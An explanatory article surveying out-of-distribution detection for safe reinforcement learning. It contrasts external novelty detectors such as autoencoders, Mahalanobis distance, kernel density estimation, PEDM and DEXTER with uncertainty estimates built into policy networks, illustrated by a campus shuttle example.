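# Detecting unfamiliar situations in safe reinforcement learning: external novelty detectors and uncertainty inside the network

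## What it means for a trained policy to meet something unfamiliar

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards for the results, and gradually learns behaviour that earns more reward. Engineers apply it to robots, vehicles and industrial controllers, often training in a simulator. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where the system must also perform reasonably or respect safety constraints, during learning or after it. One difficulty, which arises mostly after learning, is that the system meets a situation its training did not cover and continues to act as if the situation were familiar.

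Researchers disagree about how to handle unfamiliar situations. Some add a separate detector that flags them. Others change the system's own networks so that their outputs include a measure of uncertainty. A third group argues that a monitor should predict failure instead of detecting novelty.

### A vehicle on a campus

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) illustrates the problem well with an autonomous shuttle or rover that drives among pedestrians on a campus.

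A *state* is the full situation at one moment, including where the vehicle and pedestrians are, how fast they are moving and where they intend to go. An *observation* is only the part of the state that the vehicle's sensors detect. In the set-up of Lütjens and colleagues, it includes a pedestrian's position, velocity and size but not their intentions. An *action* is one of a small set of short manoeuvres. A *transition* consists of a state, the action taken in it and the state that follows. The *policy* is the learned rule for choosing an action based on the observation. The usual mathematical model, a Markov decision process, adds a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s.

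Suppose that every pedestrian in training made a little room when the vehicle came close, and the vehicle learned to rely on this. Then a person on a small personal vehicle comes down the path and does not give way. Researchers call a situation like this *out-of-distribution* (OOD) because it falls outside the *training distribution*, which is the pattern of states, actions and transitions that came up in training, together with how often each came up.

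An ordinary policy outputs an action for any input and has no way to decline. Lütjens and colleagues warn that such a policy would produce a best guess, which might well treat the newcomer as cooperative, like everybody else. One mistake can also lead to others, because the policy's actions affect the situations it meets next. If a vehicle brakes late, its next state may be even further from anything in its training, whereas an image classifier that mislabels a strange photograph can still label the next one as well as before.

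### Three ways to be unfamiliar

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sensory anomalies from semantic ones. In a *sensory* anomaly, the environment is unchanged but the sensor readings contain a systematic error that persists from one moment to the next, as when a robot's camera lens is smudged. A *semantic* anomaly is a change in how the environment itself behaves, such as altered gravity in a simulator. On the campus, an example might be wet leaves that lengthen the braking distance.

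Both terms describe disturbances, so neither covers a rarely visited state. The vehicle's sensors and brakes work and nothing has disturbed the environment, but the vehicle has ended up in a loading bay behind the library, where it almost never went during training.

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) criticize the field for lacking an agreed definition of OOD and propose two categories. *State-based OOD execution* occurs when an agent reaches a state that it encountered too little in training. *Environment-based OOD execution* occurs when the transition function in deployment differs from the one in training. They count faults in the agent's inputs or outputs as environment-based, which makes sense from the policy's side because wrong readings change the transitions it observes.

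| What is unfamiliar | On the campus | Nasvytis and colleagues | Prashant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted sensor | Smudge on the lens | Sensory anomaly | Environment-based |
| Rarely visited state | Loading bay behind the library | No term | State-based |
| Changed dynamics | Wet leaves, longer braking | Semantic anomaly | Environment-based |

The pedestrian who does not give way is unfamiliar in two ways, one after the other. Other people's behaviour is part of the vehicle's environment, so her refusal changes the dynamics, and the same state and action now lead to a different next state. A second later, she and the vehicle are closer together than they ever were in training, so the vehicle is also in a rarely visited state. Her behaviour may still be familiar at a distance, however, because familiarity is relative to the training data and, as Lütjens and colleagues point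 out, cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines while they are far off.

The kinds matter because they leave different traces. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) observe in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that every transition in a rarely visited state can remain perfectly predictable. A check on transitions alone may therefore miss such a state. When the dynamics change, each state can be ordinary in itself and only the step from one to the next wrong. Some sensor faults are just as hard to detect from single readings. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark from the same group, simulated a slow sensor by replacing each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier, so every stale reading was a normal state.

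Mittag and colleagues use the broadest definition of out-of-distribution (OOD), which covers any deployment where some component of the loop between agent and environment diverges from training, including the actuators. For example, if the steering sticks, the vehicle carries out a different command from the one the policy issued.

### Missing data and plain chance

Lütjens and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a pedestrian ahead of a vehicle will turn left or right. Her position and velocity do not reveal her decision, so some cases stay ambiguous even with unlimited data of that kind. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment or from information missing from the observation. It depends on what the vehicle can see, so a camera that showed which way she was looking might settle some of the cases.

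*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. For example, the reaction of the person on the personal vehicle to a shuttle is uncertain because no such person appeared in training, and a few thousand encounters would reduce that uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty bears most directly on unfamiliarity because it should be high where data was sparse and low where data was plentiful, however random the outcomes.

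The definition that Prashant and colleagues settle on cuts across this distinction. They first consider calling a transition OOD when the training and deployment transition functions probably differ at that point. They reject this as too narrow, because a state with highly random outcomes would pass as familiar so long as it was equally random in training. Their final condition compares the next state s₂ with the average next state that training would lead one to expect:

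P( E[s] ≠ s₂ ) > δ

where E[s] is the training average after the current state and the policy's action, and δ is a tolerance. State-based OOD execution then covers both epistemic and aleatoric causes.

Read literally, the condition can count familiar behavior as OOD. If a pedestrian turns left half the time and right half the time, the average is straight ahead, which she never does, so every turn she makes counts as OOD, even after a million observations. That may be acceptable if the purpose is to keep the vehicle away from anything unpredictable, but it is a mistake if the purpose is to find out where training was thin, because the alarm would continue however much training was added. Anyone who compares two detectors needs to know which purpose each one serves.

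The terms for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty vary between papers, which can mislead readers. Lütjens and colleagues call them "model uncertainty" and "environment uncertainty". Readers who know the phrase "environment-based OOD execution" from Prashant and colleagues will naturally take "environment uncertainty" to mean doubt about whether the environment is familiar, which is nearly the opposite of what Lütjens and colleagues mean. García and Fernández use "parameter" and "inherent" uncertainty, which correspond roughly to epistemic and aleatoric.

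### Why risk-sensitive learning is a different project

There is an older body of work on making reinforcement learning cautious, and it is easy to mistake it for an answer to the same problem. In *risk-sensitive* reinforcement learning the agent balances large rewards against catastrophes, even very improbable ones. One standard form, in the account of García and Fernández, is to maximise

E(R) − βω

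where R is the return (the total reward, with later rewards discounted), ω is some measure of risk, and β sets how heavily the risk counts. For ω a designer may take the variance of the return, or the probability of ending in an error state such as a crash.

Suppose that a child ran out at one blind corner in one of every thousand training episodes. A risk-sensitive vehicle rightly slows down at that corner, because training has already revealed the danger. García and Fernández note that learning the probability of an error state requires visiting error states repeatedly. Training supplied no such probability for the person who does not give way, and raising β does not create one. Lütjens and colleagues therefore describe their work as mainly orthogonal to risk-sensitive methods, and suggest that a policy could combine the two.

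Both projects penalise variance, but they use the word differently. In the risk-sensitive project, it is the spread of returns that a given way of driving produces through chance. In the vehicle of Lütjens and colleagues, it is the spread among many predictions of the same collision, made by several networks, and it is meant to be large where those networks had little training data. A situation that was common in training but has widely varying outcomes has a high variance in the first sense and should have a low one in the second.

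The separation is incomplete. One branch of the work that García and Fernández survey plans for the worst case over a set of possible transition functions, which guards against missing knowledge. Lütjens and colleagues grant that some risk-sensitive research also targets model uncertainty, but say that it does not readily apply to neural networks.

### Inside the policy or outside it

An *external detector* is a model, separate from the policy's networks, that scores how unfamiliar a situation is. An engineer could add one to a finished vehicle without changing the driving software. *Internal uncertainty* is an uncertainty estimate from the networks that choose or evaluate actions. To get it, engineers change how those networks are structured, trained or run.

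Lütjens and colleagues write in their introduction, citing the survey by García and Fernández, that much existing work in safe reinforcement learning has used "external novelty detectors or internal modifications" to identify environment or model uncertainty. Nothing in the paper supports pairing external detectors with environment uncertainty and internal modifications with model uncertainty.

The survey does not make that distinction. It divides methods into those that change the optimality criterion, which is the quantity the agent maximises, and those that change the exploration process, which is how the agent tries things out while learning. The published abstract gives the same two categories, and *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) restates them as reward shaping and safe exploration. The survey does use the word "external", but for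 knowledge from outside the learning process, such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice.

García and Fernández come closest to this contrast in a subsection on learners that ask a teacher for help. Clouse's 1997 learner asks for help when its estimated values for the available actions are all similar, which it treats as a sign of uncertainty. García and Fernández object that this measure misleads in a maze, where the true values really are similar. Hailu and Sommer's 1998 robot uses a novelty test instead, asking for help when the current state is too far from every state its network already covers. But the same neurons test for novelty and drive the robot, so neither method is external by the definitions above. The contrast between external and internal methods is useful and is best credited to Lütjens and colleagues themselves, although their footnote is misleading.

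The distinction between external detectors and uncertainty inside the network is not always clear. For example, an outside scorer can read the policy's own features, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes such a scorer for robots. A small network learns, from familiar data only, to imitate a second network with frozen random weights, and poor imitation signals novelty. Both networks take as input the policy's internal encoding of what the robot observes. The scorer counts as an external detector because it is a separate model, but it can only respond to differences that the policy's encoding has preserved.

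Other researchers classify monitors by their inputs. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a failure detector internal if it probes the policy's hidden states and external if it uses only observations and emitted actions, so a probe of hidden states counts as internal even when it is separate from the policy. This distinction is hard to apply consistently, even within the paper, which lists the scorer just described as external although it takes the policy's encoding as input. *InFeR* (2025), a system for visual navigation, is easier to classify because it builds detection into the policy itself, partly to save computation.

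The other borderline case is a separate model made up of an *ensemble*, several networks trained for the same task. Disagreement among the members is a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, and ensembles are a popular way to build uncertainty into the policy itself. But PEDM, a detector that Haider and colleagues proposed in 2023, is an ensemble that only predicts the next state from the current state and action. It raises an alarm when the actual next state differs too much from the prediction. Mittag and colleagues include it in their benchmark alongside a detector that scores the disagreement among separately trained predictors. Both detectors are external, despite using ensembles, because none of their networks chooses or evaluates an action.

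### Scores, thresholds and alarms

Whether the signal comes from an external detector or from inside the network, it usually becomes a *novelty score*, a number that rises as a situation looks less like the training data. An alarm sounds when the score passes a *threshold*. An alarm in a familiar situation is a *false alarm*, and the lack of an alarm in an unfamiliar one is a *missed alarm*. The five campus cases below and their scores are invented.

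| Case | Unfamiliar? | Score | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student crosses and makes room | No | 0.1 | Silence | Silence |
| Two walkers stop and wait | No | 0.3 | Silence | Silence |
| Jogger cuts in, then makes room | No | 0.6 | False alarm | Silence |
| Rider does not give way | Yes | 0.5 | Alarm | Missed alarm |
| Position reading drops out | Yes | 0.9 | Alarm | Alarm |

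With the threshold at 0.4, the detector catches both unfamiliar cases but also flags one of the three familiar ones. At 0.7, it no longer raises that false alarm, but it misses the rider. No threshold classifies all five cases correctly, because the familiar jogger scores higher than the unfamiliar rider.

Researchers often want a measure of the scores that does not depend on any one threshold. The most common is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUROC*), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores above a randomly chosen familiar one. The two unfamiliar cases and three familiar ones here make six pairs. The dropped reading scores above all three familiar cases and the rider scores above two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking would give 1, and random scores would give 0.5 on average.

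AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged. It does not determine where to set the threshold or identify which pairs were ranked incorrectly. In this example, the one incorrectly ranked pair involves the rider, the case the vehicle most needed to catch.

In a moving vehicle, a new score arrives at every step, and theiming of detection matters. Mittag and colleagues therefore also report *detection delay*, the number of steps between the start of a disturbance and the first score above the threshold. A shuttle that travels at five metres per second and makes ten decisions per second covers ten metres during a delay of twenty steps.

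## The case for a separate detector that checks observations

The simplest external detector scores one observation at a time. Engineers fit it to the observations from training, and it measures how far each new observation departs from them, regardless of the action the policy chooses. The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. *A Real-Time Novelty Detector for a Mobile Robot* (2000) names the Kohonen novelty filter as the best-known example. This neural network learns to reproduce familiar inputs, so the difference between a new input and the network's output shows which part is unfamiliar. The paper also mentions Taylor and MacIntyre's detector of machinery faults, which learned from recordings of a machine running without problems and treated any deviation from them as novel.

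Taylor and MacIntyre needed no recordings of faults, which is one of the main attractions of the approach. A detector that learns from failures needs examples of them, which for the campus shuttle would be collisions and near misses. Even a large set of examples would cover only the kinds of failure that had already happened. Ordinary driving data takes little extra effort to collect, because training the policy has already produced it.

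Keeping the detector separate also suits the way engineers test systems. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, argue that engineers cannot completely test or formally verify an autonomous system that relies on learned perception, partly because they cannot foresee every situation it will meet. They therefore add a monitor that reads the system's data through defined interfaces and checks in real time whether developers trained or tested the system for the current situation. A team can evaluate such a monitor on stored images, without a vehicle, and replace it with a better one without altering the driving software, so the policy remains the one that passed its safety tests.

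Another argument for a separate detector is that a network's own uncertainty estimate is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where it matters most. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) warn that ensemble, bootstrap and dropout methods "may not efficiently provide accurate uncertainty estimates" for inputs very different from the training data. All three methods measure how much several predictions differ. An ensemble gets its predictions from several networks, bootstrapping trains each of those networks on its own random resample of the data, and dropout runs one network many times with random units switched off. On an input unlike anything in training, nothing guarantees that the predictions will differ, and they may all be wrong in the same way.

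Richter and Roy instead used an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The correct output is the input itself, so the system can measure the error immediately, even for a new image. This is an advantage over comparing guesses with one another. But an autoencoder is also a neural network running on an unfamiliar input, and a low error does not prove that the input is familiar.

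### Richter and Roy's robot

In his 2017 doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, Richter considers a robot that has to reach a goal as fast as possible without being given a map. Such robots typically use a *receding-horizon* planner, which plans a short path using the map built so far, then replans as the robot follows that path and sees new areas. Most of these planners consider only actions inside the known part of the map, so the robot has to approach every blind corner slowly, even in a building where every corridor so far has continued around the corner.

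Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy replaced the rule with a learned estimate of the probability that an action reaching beyond the visible area will end in a collision. In 2015 they reported that their planner was 80% faster than one that had to guarantee safety, in types of environment for which it had dense training data. It reached more than 8 metres per second in cluttered indoor spaces it had no map of. The estimate was Bayesian, so it started from a prior assumption and moved away from it as relevant training examples accumulated. In an unfamiliar place the prior dominated, and the robot drove cautiously without a separate alarm.

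The 2017 system used a deep network to predict collisions directly from camera images, which show things well beyond the range at which the robot could reliably measure the shape of its surroundings. But a deep network does not automatically return to a cautious prior when an image is unfamiliar, so Richter and Roy needed another way to trigger caution.

Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019) report in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* that the robot was a model race car that drove through a hallway. Richter and Roy trained an autoencoder on the car's training images. For each new image, the system computes the mean squared difference between the pixels of the original and the autoencoder's reconstruction. If this error is below a threshold, the planner relies on the collision network. Otherwise, the system ignores the network's predictions and the robot reverts to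 a safe prior behaviour. Critics of the method object to this all-or-nothing switch.

Richter and Roy set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the errors on the training images. With 10,000 training images, only 100 would have errors above the threshold. Japkowicz and colleagues, who introduced this kind of detector in 1995, had based their threshold on the largest error for any training example, so one blurred image could raise it. A percentile is less affected by such outliers, and setting it requires no novel images. *Evaluating the Use of Reconstruction Error for Novelty Localization* (2021) describes the percentile threshold as a low-cost solution and credits it to Richter and Roy.

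In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than a safe baseline policy. In novel ones it reverted to the prior behaviour and gained no speed. The 50% gain reflects how useful the collision network was, while the detector made it acceptable to run that network in a building nobody had checked. Richter and Roy claim that a learning system with this capability can go into arbitrary environments without concern for whether its training was appropriate. That holds only if the autoencoder catches every kind of novelty that would mislead the collision network. Their evidence was narrower. Chen and colleagues report that Richter and Roy acknowledged that their environment was highly structured and that a pixel-by-pixel error would not work well on more varied images, such as those from real roads.

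The unfamiliar images also became training data for the next round. The robot labelled its own data, so the system could start untrained. At first every image is novel and the robot drives at its cautious speed. If it collects images of an office corridor and engineers train both networks on them, the reconstruction error stays below the threshold on the next visit and the robot speeds up. The detector would still flag images of a warehouse as novel until the robot had gathered data there too.

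Both networks have to learn from the same data for this to work. If engineers retrained only the collision network, the robot would keep moving slowly through corridors it could now handle. Retraining only the autoencoder would be dangerous, because the detector would stop flagging places the collision network had never learned. Engineers can still replace the detector on its own if they train the new one only on images the collision network has also learned from. New images should go to the collision network first. In Rausch and colleagues' design, a monitor records novel images, developers use them to retrain the perception system, and then they retrain the autoencoder on the same images.

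Because the detector was separate, Richter and Roy could also test the principle without a robot. They trained an autoencoder on images of handwritten digits and then gave it letters in unusual fonts. Rausch and colleagues repeated the test with an autoencoder that compressed each 784-pixel image through three layers of 50 units. After training on 30,000 digits, it classified all 100 test digits as familiar and all 100 letters as novel. But when they left three of the ten digits out of training, the same design accepted 83% of the unfamiliar digits as familiar.

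### Three ways to score an observation

Besides reconstruction error, two older statistical scores are common, and Mittag and colleagues include all three in their benchmark. The autoencoder's score is

z = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

where x is the observation as a list of numbers, f is the *encoder* that compresses it, and g is the *decoder* that rebuilds it. The double bars with the square mean that the differences are squared and added up. The compression matters, because a network with unlimited room could simply copy its input and would rebuild everything perfectly. With little room, it has to exploit regularities in the training data, and an input that breaks those regularities comes out wrong.

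Suppose the campus shuttle has two speed readings, one from its wheels and one from satellite positioning. An engineer rescales each to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training data, where the two have a correlation of 0.9. The best linear autoencoder that keeps only one number would keep the average of the two readings and output it as its reconstruction of both. It turns (1.5, 1.5) into 1.5 and then back into (1.5, 1.5), with an error of 0. It turns (1.5, −1.5) into 0 and then into (0, 0), with an error of 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. In the second case the wheels are turning faster than usual while the vehicle moves more slowly than usual, as might happen on wet leaves. Neither reading is unusual on its own, since about 13% of readings lie at least that far from the mean if they follow a bell curve.

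*Mahalanobis distance* needs no neural network. It measures how far an observation lies from the training mean, after allowing for how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. Its square is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the mean of the training observations and Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of the variances and of how each pair of readings moves together. For two readings with means of 0, variances of 1 and correlation ρ, the formula reduces to

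d² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.9, the denominator is 0.19. The point (1.5, 1.5) gives (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19, or about 2.4. For (1.5, −1.5), the middle term changes sign, giving (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45. Both points are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, and a check on each reading separately would treat them alike.

| Wheel and satellite speed | Autoencoder error | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
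|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 2.4 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 4.5 | 45 |
| (10, 10) | 0 | 105 |

The last row shows why it can help to use both scores. The two readings agree, so this autoencoder rebuilds them perfectly, even though the vehicle never came near that speed in training. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) combines the two scores for image data.

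The Mahalanobis formula becomes unstable when two readings are almost copies of each other, because 1 − ρ² is then close to zero and tiny differences between them produce very large scores. Mittag and colleagues address this by adding a small constant λ to each variance before inverting the matrix. The formula is also limited because it treats the training data as one roughly elliptical cloud around its mean.

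*Kernel density estimation* drops that assumption. It places a small bell curve on every training observation and averages the curves to estimate how densely the training data covers each point. With n training observations xᵢ of d numbers each, the estimate and the score are

p(x) = (1 / nhᵈ) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

z = −log p(x)

Σᵢ means a sum over the training observations, K is the bell curve, and h is the *bandwidth*, which sets the width of each curve.

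If the shuttle always drove two metres to the left of a path's centre line when outbound and two metres to the right when returning, its average position would be the centre line, where it never drove. Mahalanobis distance would give the centre line a score of 0, the most familiar value possible, and both usual positions a score of 1. A kernel density estimate with a bandwidth of half a metre would give the centre line about 8.2 and the usual positions about 0.9, correctly ranking the centre line as less familiar. With a bandwidth of two metres, the scores would be about 2.1 and 2.2, and the centre line would again look more familiar than the usual positions, though only slightly. The designer has to choose the bandwidth well, and the method also gets worse as the number of readings grows.

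### What the detector should look at

All three formulas accept any list of numbers as x, so the designer must choose what to use. Raw camera pixels contain many details that are irrelevant to driving, such as the shape of clouds and the colour of shop signs, two examples given by Chen and colleagues. They also altered one image in two ways, by adding random noise and by raising the brightness. The mean squared error was almost the same for both, 91.7 and 90.6, even though image networks tend to cope much better with a change in brightness than with noise.

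*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018) found a similar problem with a simulated robot car that drove among unfamiliar textures and could either continue or ask for help. Scoring images only by their probability generally gave a poor trade-off between autonomy and safety, because the score contained little information about the task.

Chen and colleagues addressed this by taking the relevant parts of the image from the driving network itself. Their network predicts a steering angle from a view of the road. A technique called VisualBackProp finds the pixels that contribute most to the prediction, and the autoencoder receives a picture of those pixels instead of the original image. They also replaced mean squared error with a similarity index that compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.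 After training on road images from Mountain View, California, the autoencoder produced copies whose average similarity to the input was about 0.7 for new road images and almost 0 for images from an indoor track for model cars. The detector flagged all 500 track images. This was a fairly easy test, since a Californian road and an indoor track look very different. The comparison with the older method is more informative, because using the original pixels with mean squared error separated the same two sets of images less clearly.

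Rausch and colleagues also use the classifier they want to monitor. They first narrow the middle of the autoencoder to about as many units as there are image classes. They then pass both the original image and the rebuilt copy to the classifier and raise an alarm if it assigns them to different classes. In their digit experiment, this caught all 100 images of the withheld digits and all 100 letters. It also flagged 20 of the 100 familiar digits. They accept these false alarms because they consider them less critical for safety than missed detections, but a false alarm on one in five familiar images would leave Richter and Roy's car driving at its cautious speed much of the time.

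Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, go further and score the policy's features without using the raw observation at all. Their policies play Atari video games. The features f(s) are the outputs of the policy network's second-to-last layer, just before the network turns them into action probabilities. Zhang and colleagues group the states by the action the policy chose, and for each action c they compute a mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c. The score of a new state is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group:

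M(s) = min_c (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

A state therefore counts as familiar if its features resemble those that usually go with at least one of the actions.

They assume that the features within each group follow a multivariate bell curve. Squared Mahalanobis distances then follow a chi-squared distribution, so the designer can set a threshold for any tolerated rate of false alarms. With two features and a rate of 1%, the threshold is about 9.2. The first pair of speed readings in the table would pass, and the other two would raise an alarm. Strictly, the chi-squared distribution applies to the distance from a state's own group. Using the distance from the nearest group instead can only lower the score, so if the assumption holds, false alarms should be no more frequent than the designer intended.

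If the data used to fit the detector contains bad observations, they stretch the estimated cloud, and other bad observations then seem closer to it. Zhang and colleagues' robust variant finds the subset of a given size that forms the tightest cloud and computes the mean and covariance from that subset alone. They tested both versions on random noise, on *adversarial* changes (small alterations calculated to make the policy choose its worst action) and on frames from other games. When the data was contaminated, the robust version did as well as the ordinary one or significantly better. A frame from a different game is a much larger change than a pedestrian who does not give way, so detecting such frames is weak evidence that the detector would catch subtler cases.

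Zhang and colleagues also ran their detector during training and deleted the states it flagged, which reduced the harm that bad observations did to learning. Richter and Roy instead kept the flagged images for training. Both choices are sensible, because an agent has nothing useful to learn from random noise added to a game frame, while a robot does need to learn about a new corridor. But the novelty score can be equally high in both cases, so someone has to decide in advance, or check afterwards, which kind of novelty the system is collecting.

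A detector that reads the policy's features also loses some of its independence. It is still external, but engineers have to refit it after retraining the policy because the features change. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem throughout training and handled it by re-estimating the means and covariances from a moving window of recent data. An autoencoder on raw images would still give the same scores after the policy was retrained, although its training data might no longer match the policy's.

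### Terrain, a Mars rover and a planning loop

Roboticists have also applied observation scores to the ground ahead of a robot. *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (Wellhausen et al., 2020) compared several detectors on colour images, depth images and *surface normals*, which give the direction each patch of ground faces. The best detector, a *normalizing flow* that used all three inputs, reached an AUROC above 0.95. Like kernel density estimation, a normalizing flow estimates how probable an observation is, but it uses a neural network to transform the data step by step into a simple known distribution. Depth probably helps because a shadow and a hole can look alike in a colour image.

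*Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring* (2024) uses autoencoders on data from Curiosity, NASA's rover on Mars. The method resembles Richter and Roy's, but it adds up the absolute errors instead of their squares, which gives one very large error less weight. It also uses a higher threshold, the 99.9th percentile of the training errors, to reduce the number of samples that require in-depth investigation. The paper suggests using the whole list of errors in future instead of their sum. That could help an investigator, since each error belongs to a particular input.

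*Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) makes the autoencoder part of planning. The autoencoder works on the compressed representation of a situation in a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what would happen after a given action. The planner then uses the novelty score to compute the policy, so the score helps determine the robot's actions. Richter and Roy's detector only determined when to stop trusting a network. Replacing the autoencoder here would therefore change how the robot behaves, even when no alarm would have sounded.

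## The case for a separate detector that checks how the environment responds

Suppose the campus shuttle brakes on wet leaves. A model fitted to its earlier drives predicts a speed of 1.0 metre per second at the next step, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the sensors measure 1.5. The shuttle spent much of its training at about 1.5 metres per second, so a detector that scores each observation separately finds nothing unusual. But the reading is (1.5 − 1.0) / 0.1 = 5 standard deviations from the prediction. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, one this large occurs less than once in a million steps.

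The speed is strange only because the shuttle was braking. A detector of single observations estimates p(s′), how common a state is overall, while a transition detector estimates p(s′ | s, a), how common it is after a particular state and action. Comparing the wheel speed with the satellite speed would not help, since both sensors may correctly report 1.5.

An engineer can adapt the older scores to this purpose. Mittag and colleagues note that an autoencoder can take a transition as input instead of a state. For the shuttle, the input would then be its speed, the braking command and the speed that followed. This combination could be unfamiliar even if each value were familiar. Alternatively, the detector can predict the next state and use the prediction error as the score.

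### Predicting the next state

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, note that methods for detecting sensor noise already apply to most reinforcement learning systems, while changes in the dynamics had received little attention. They therefore define an out-of-distribution situation as a severe perturbation that shifts the transition function. They expect the detector to respond to severe perturbations, which should hurt the policy's performance, but not to perturbations so minor that the policy does as well as before. They leave the cases in between open.

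Their detector, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), works as follows:

1. Run the finished policy in the training environment, record its transitions and set some of them aside for validation.
2. Give each of five networks its own bootstrap resample of the rest. Train it to output a mean μ and a variance σ² for every feature of the next state, given the current state and action.
3. In deployment, draw 200 possible next states from each network's output, 1,000 in all, and compare each with the state that actually follows.
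4. Raise an alarm if the combined error reaches a threshold calculated from the validation data.

For each feature, training minimises

log σ² / 2 + (s′ − μ)² / 2σ²

A network that always output a large variance would pay for it in the first term, and one whose variance was too small would pay in the second. The variance covers aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between the five networks cover epistemic uncertainty. The error of one sampled state ŝ, and the score h that combines all the errors, are

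d(ŝ, s′) = (1/m) Σᵢ (ŝᵢ − s′ᵢ)²

h = aggr { d(ŝ₁, s′), …, d(ŝ₁₀₀₀, s′) }

where m is the number of features and "aggr" stands for a rule such as taking the smallest error or the average. Haider and colleagues call this choice nontrivial, because it determines how sensitive the detector is. In the braking example, suppose that all five networks predict 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 1,000 sampled speeds will typically be about 1.32, so none of them comes close to 1.5.

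| Measured speed | Smallest error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Almost 0 | 0.01 |
| 1.2 | Almost 0 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

The smallest error stays near zero as long as any sample is close to the outcome, and it rises only when the outcome falls outside the whole spread. The average error also rises when an outcome is hard to predict. On loose gravel, where braking varies more and the standard deviation might be 0.3, an ordinary speed of 1.0 would have an average error of 0.09. That is more than the 0.05 for an outcome two standard deviations from the mean on asphalt. Mittag and colleagues describe this as a general problem with transition models, since a large error can come from an anomaly or from a transition that was always hard to predict.

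Using the smallest error has the opposite weakness. Where training data is scarce, the five networks disagree and their samples scatter, so one will probably land near the actual outcome. The detector would then raise no alarm where the networks had the least data. It can detect failed predictions, but it can't tell when the networks had too little data to make a reliable one.

Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), running (HalfCheetah), reaching for a target with an arm (Reacher) and pushing an object (Pusher). In each of 100 episodes, a disturbance began at a random time and lasted until the end. When a force began acting on the Pusher's arm after 50 steps, the error of most samples rose sharply. According to Nasvytis and colleagues, PEDM beat its competitors in almost all the environments with changed dynamics. On older tests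 with disturbed observations, it tied with RIQN (recurrent implicit quantile network), a 2021 detector that predicts several future states from the history of the episode.

### Disturbances that only show over time

PEDM scores each step separately, and Nasvytis and colleagues argued in 2024 that this makes it miss disturbances that persist. Suppose the shuttle is parked and its satellite receiver misplaces it by about half a metre, in a new random direction at every step. One error gives no information about the next, so the model's best prediction is an error of zero. Then a fault makes each error 0.95 times the last plus a small random change. The position is now off in the same direction for many steps at a time, but the errors are no larger on average than before. Because the model still predicts zero, its mistakes are no larger either, and a one-step score does not detect the fault.

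Nasvytis and colleagues' simplest test is close to this example. The agent observes a single number that is random noise, and at some point the noise becomes correlated over time. PEDM had an AUROC of 0.51 when each value depended on the previous one and 0.50 when it depended on the value two steps back, which is no better than chance.

Their own detector, DEXTER (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations), uses a window of the last ten states. For each reading, such as speed, it computes hundreds of statistics of the ten values, including the median, the number of peaks and the autocorrelation, which measures how closely values resemble earlier ones. An *isolation forest* then turns these statistics into a score. Each of its random trees repeatedly splits the training data at a random value of one statistic. A window with unusual statistics tends to end up alone after a few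 splits, while a typical one needs many, so a short path through the trees means a high score. DEXTER fits one forest to each reading and averages the scores. In the simplest test it reached AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.83.

In harder tests, Nasvytis and colleagues added noise to the observations in CartPole, Reacher and Acrobot (a jointed pendulum), or to the state in CartPole and Reacher. The noise reduced the policy's reward by about 1%, 25% or 50%. The policy had trained with noise of the same strength, so only the correlation in the noise was new. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 tests with noisy observations and 11 of 12 with noisy dynamics, while PEDM averaged 0.59 and 0.57 on the two sets. But DEXTER was unreliable with noisy dynamics on Reacher, where its AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70.

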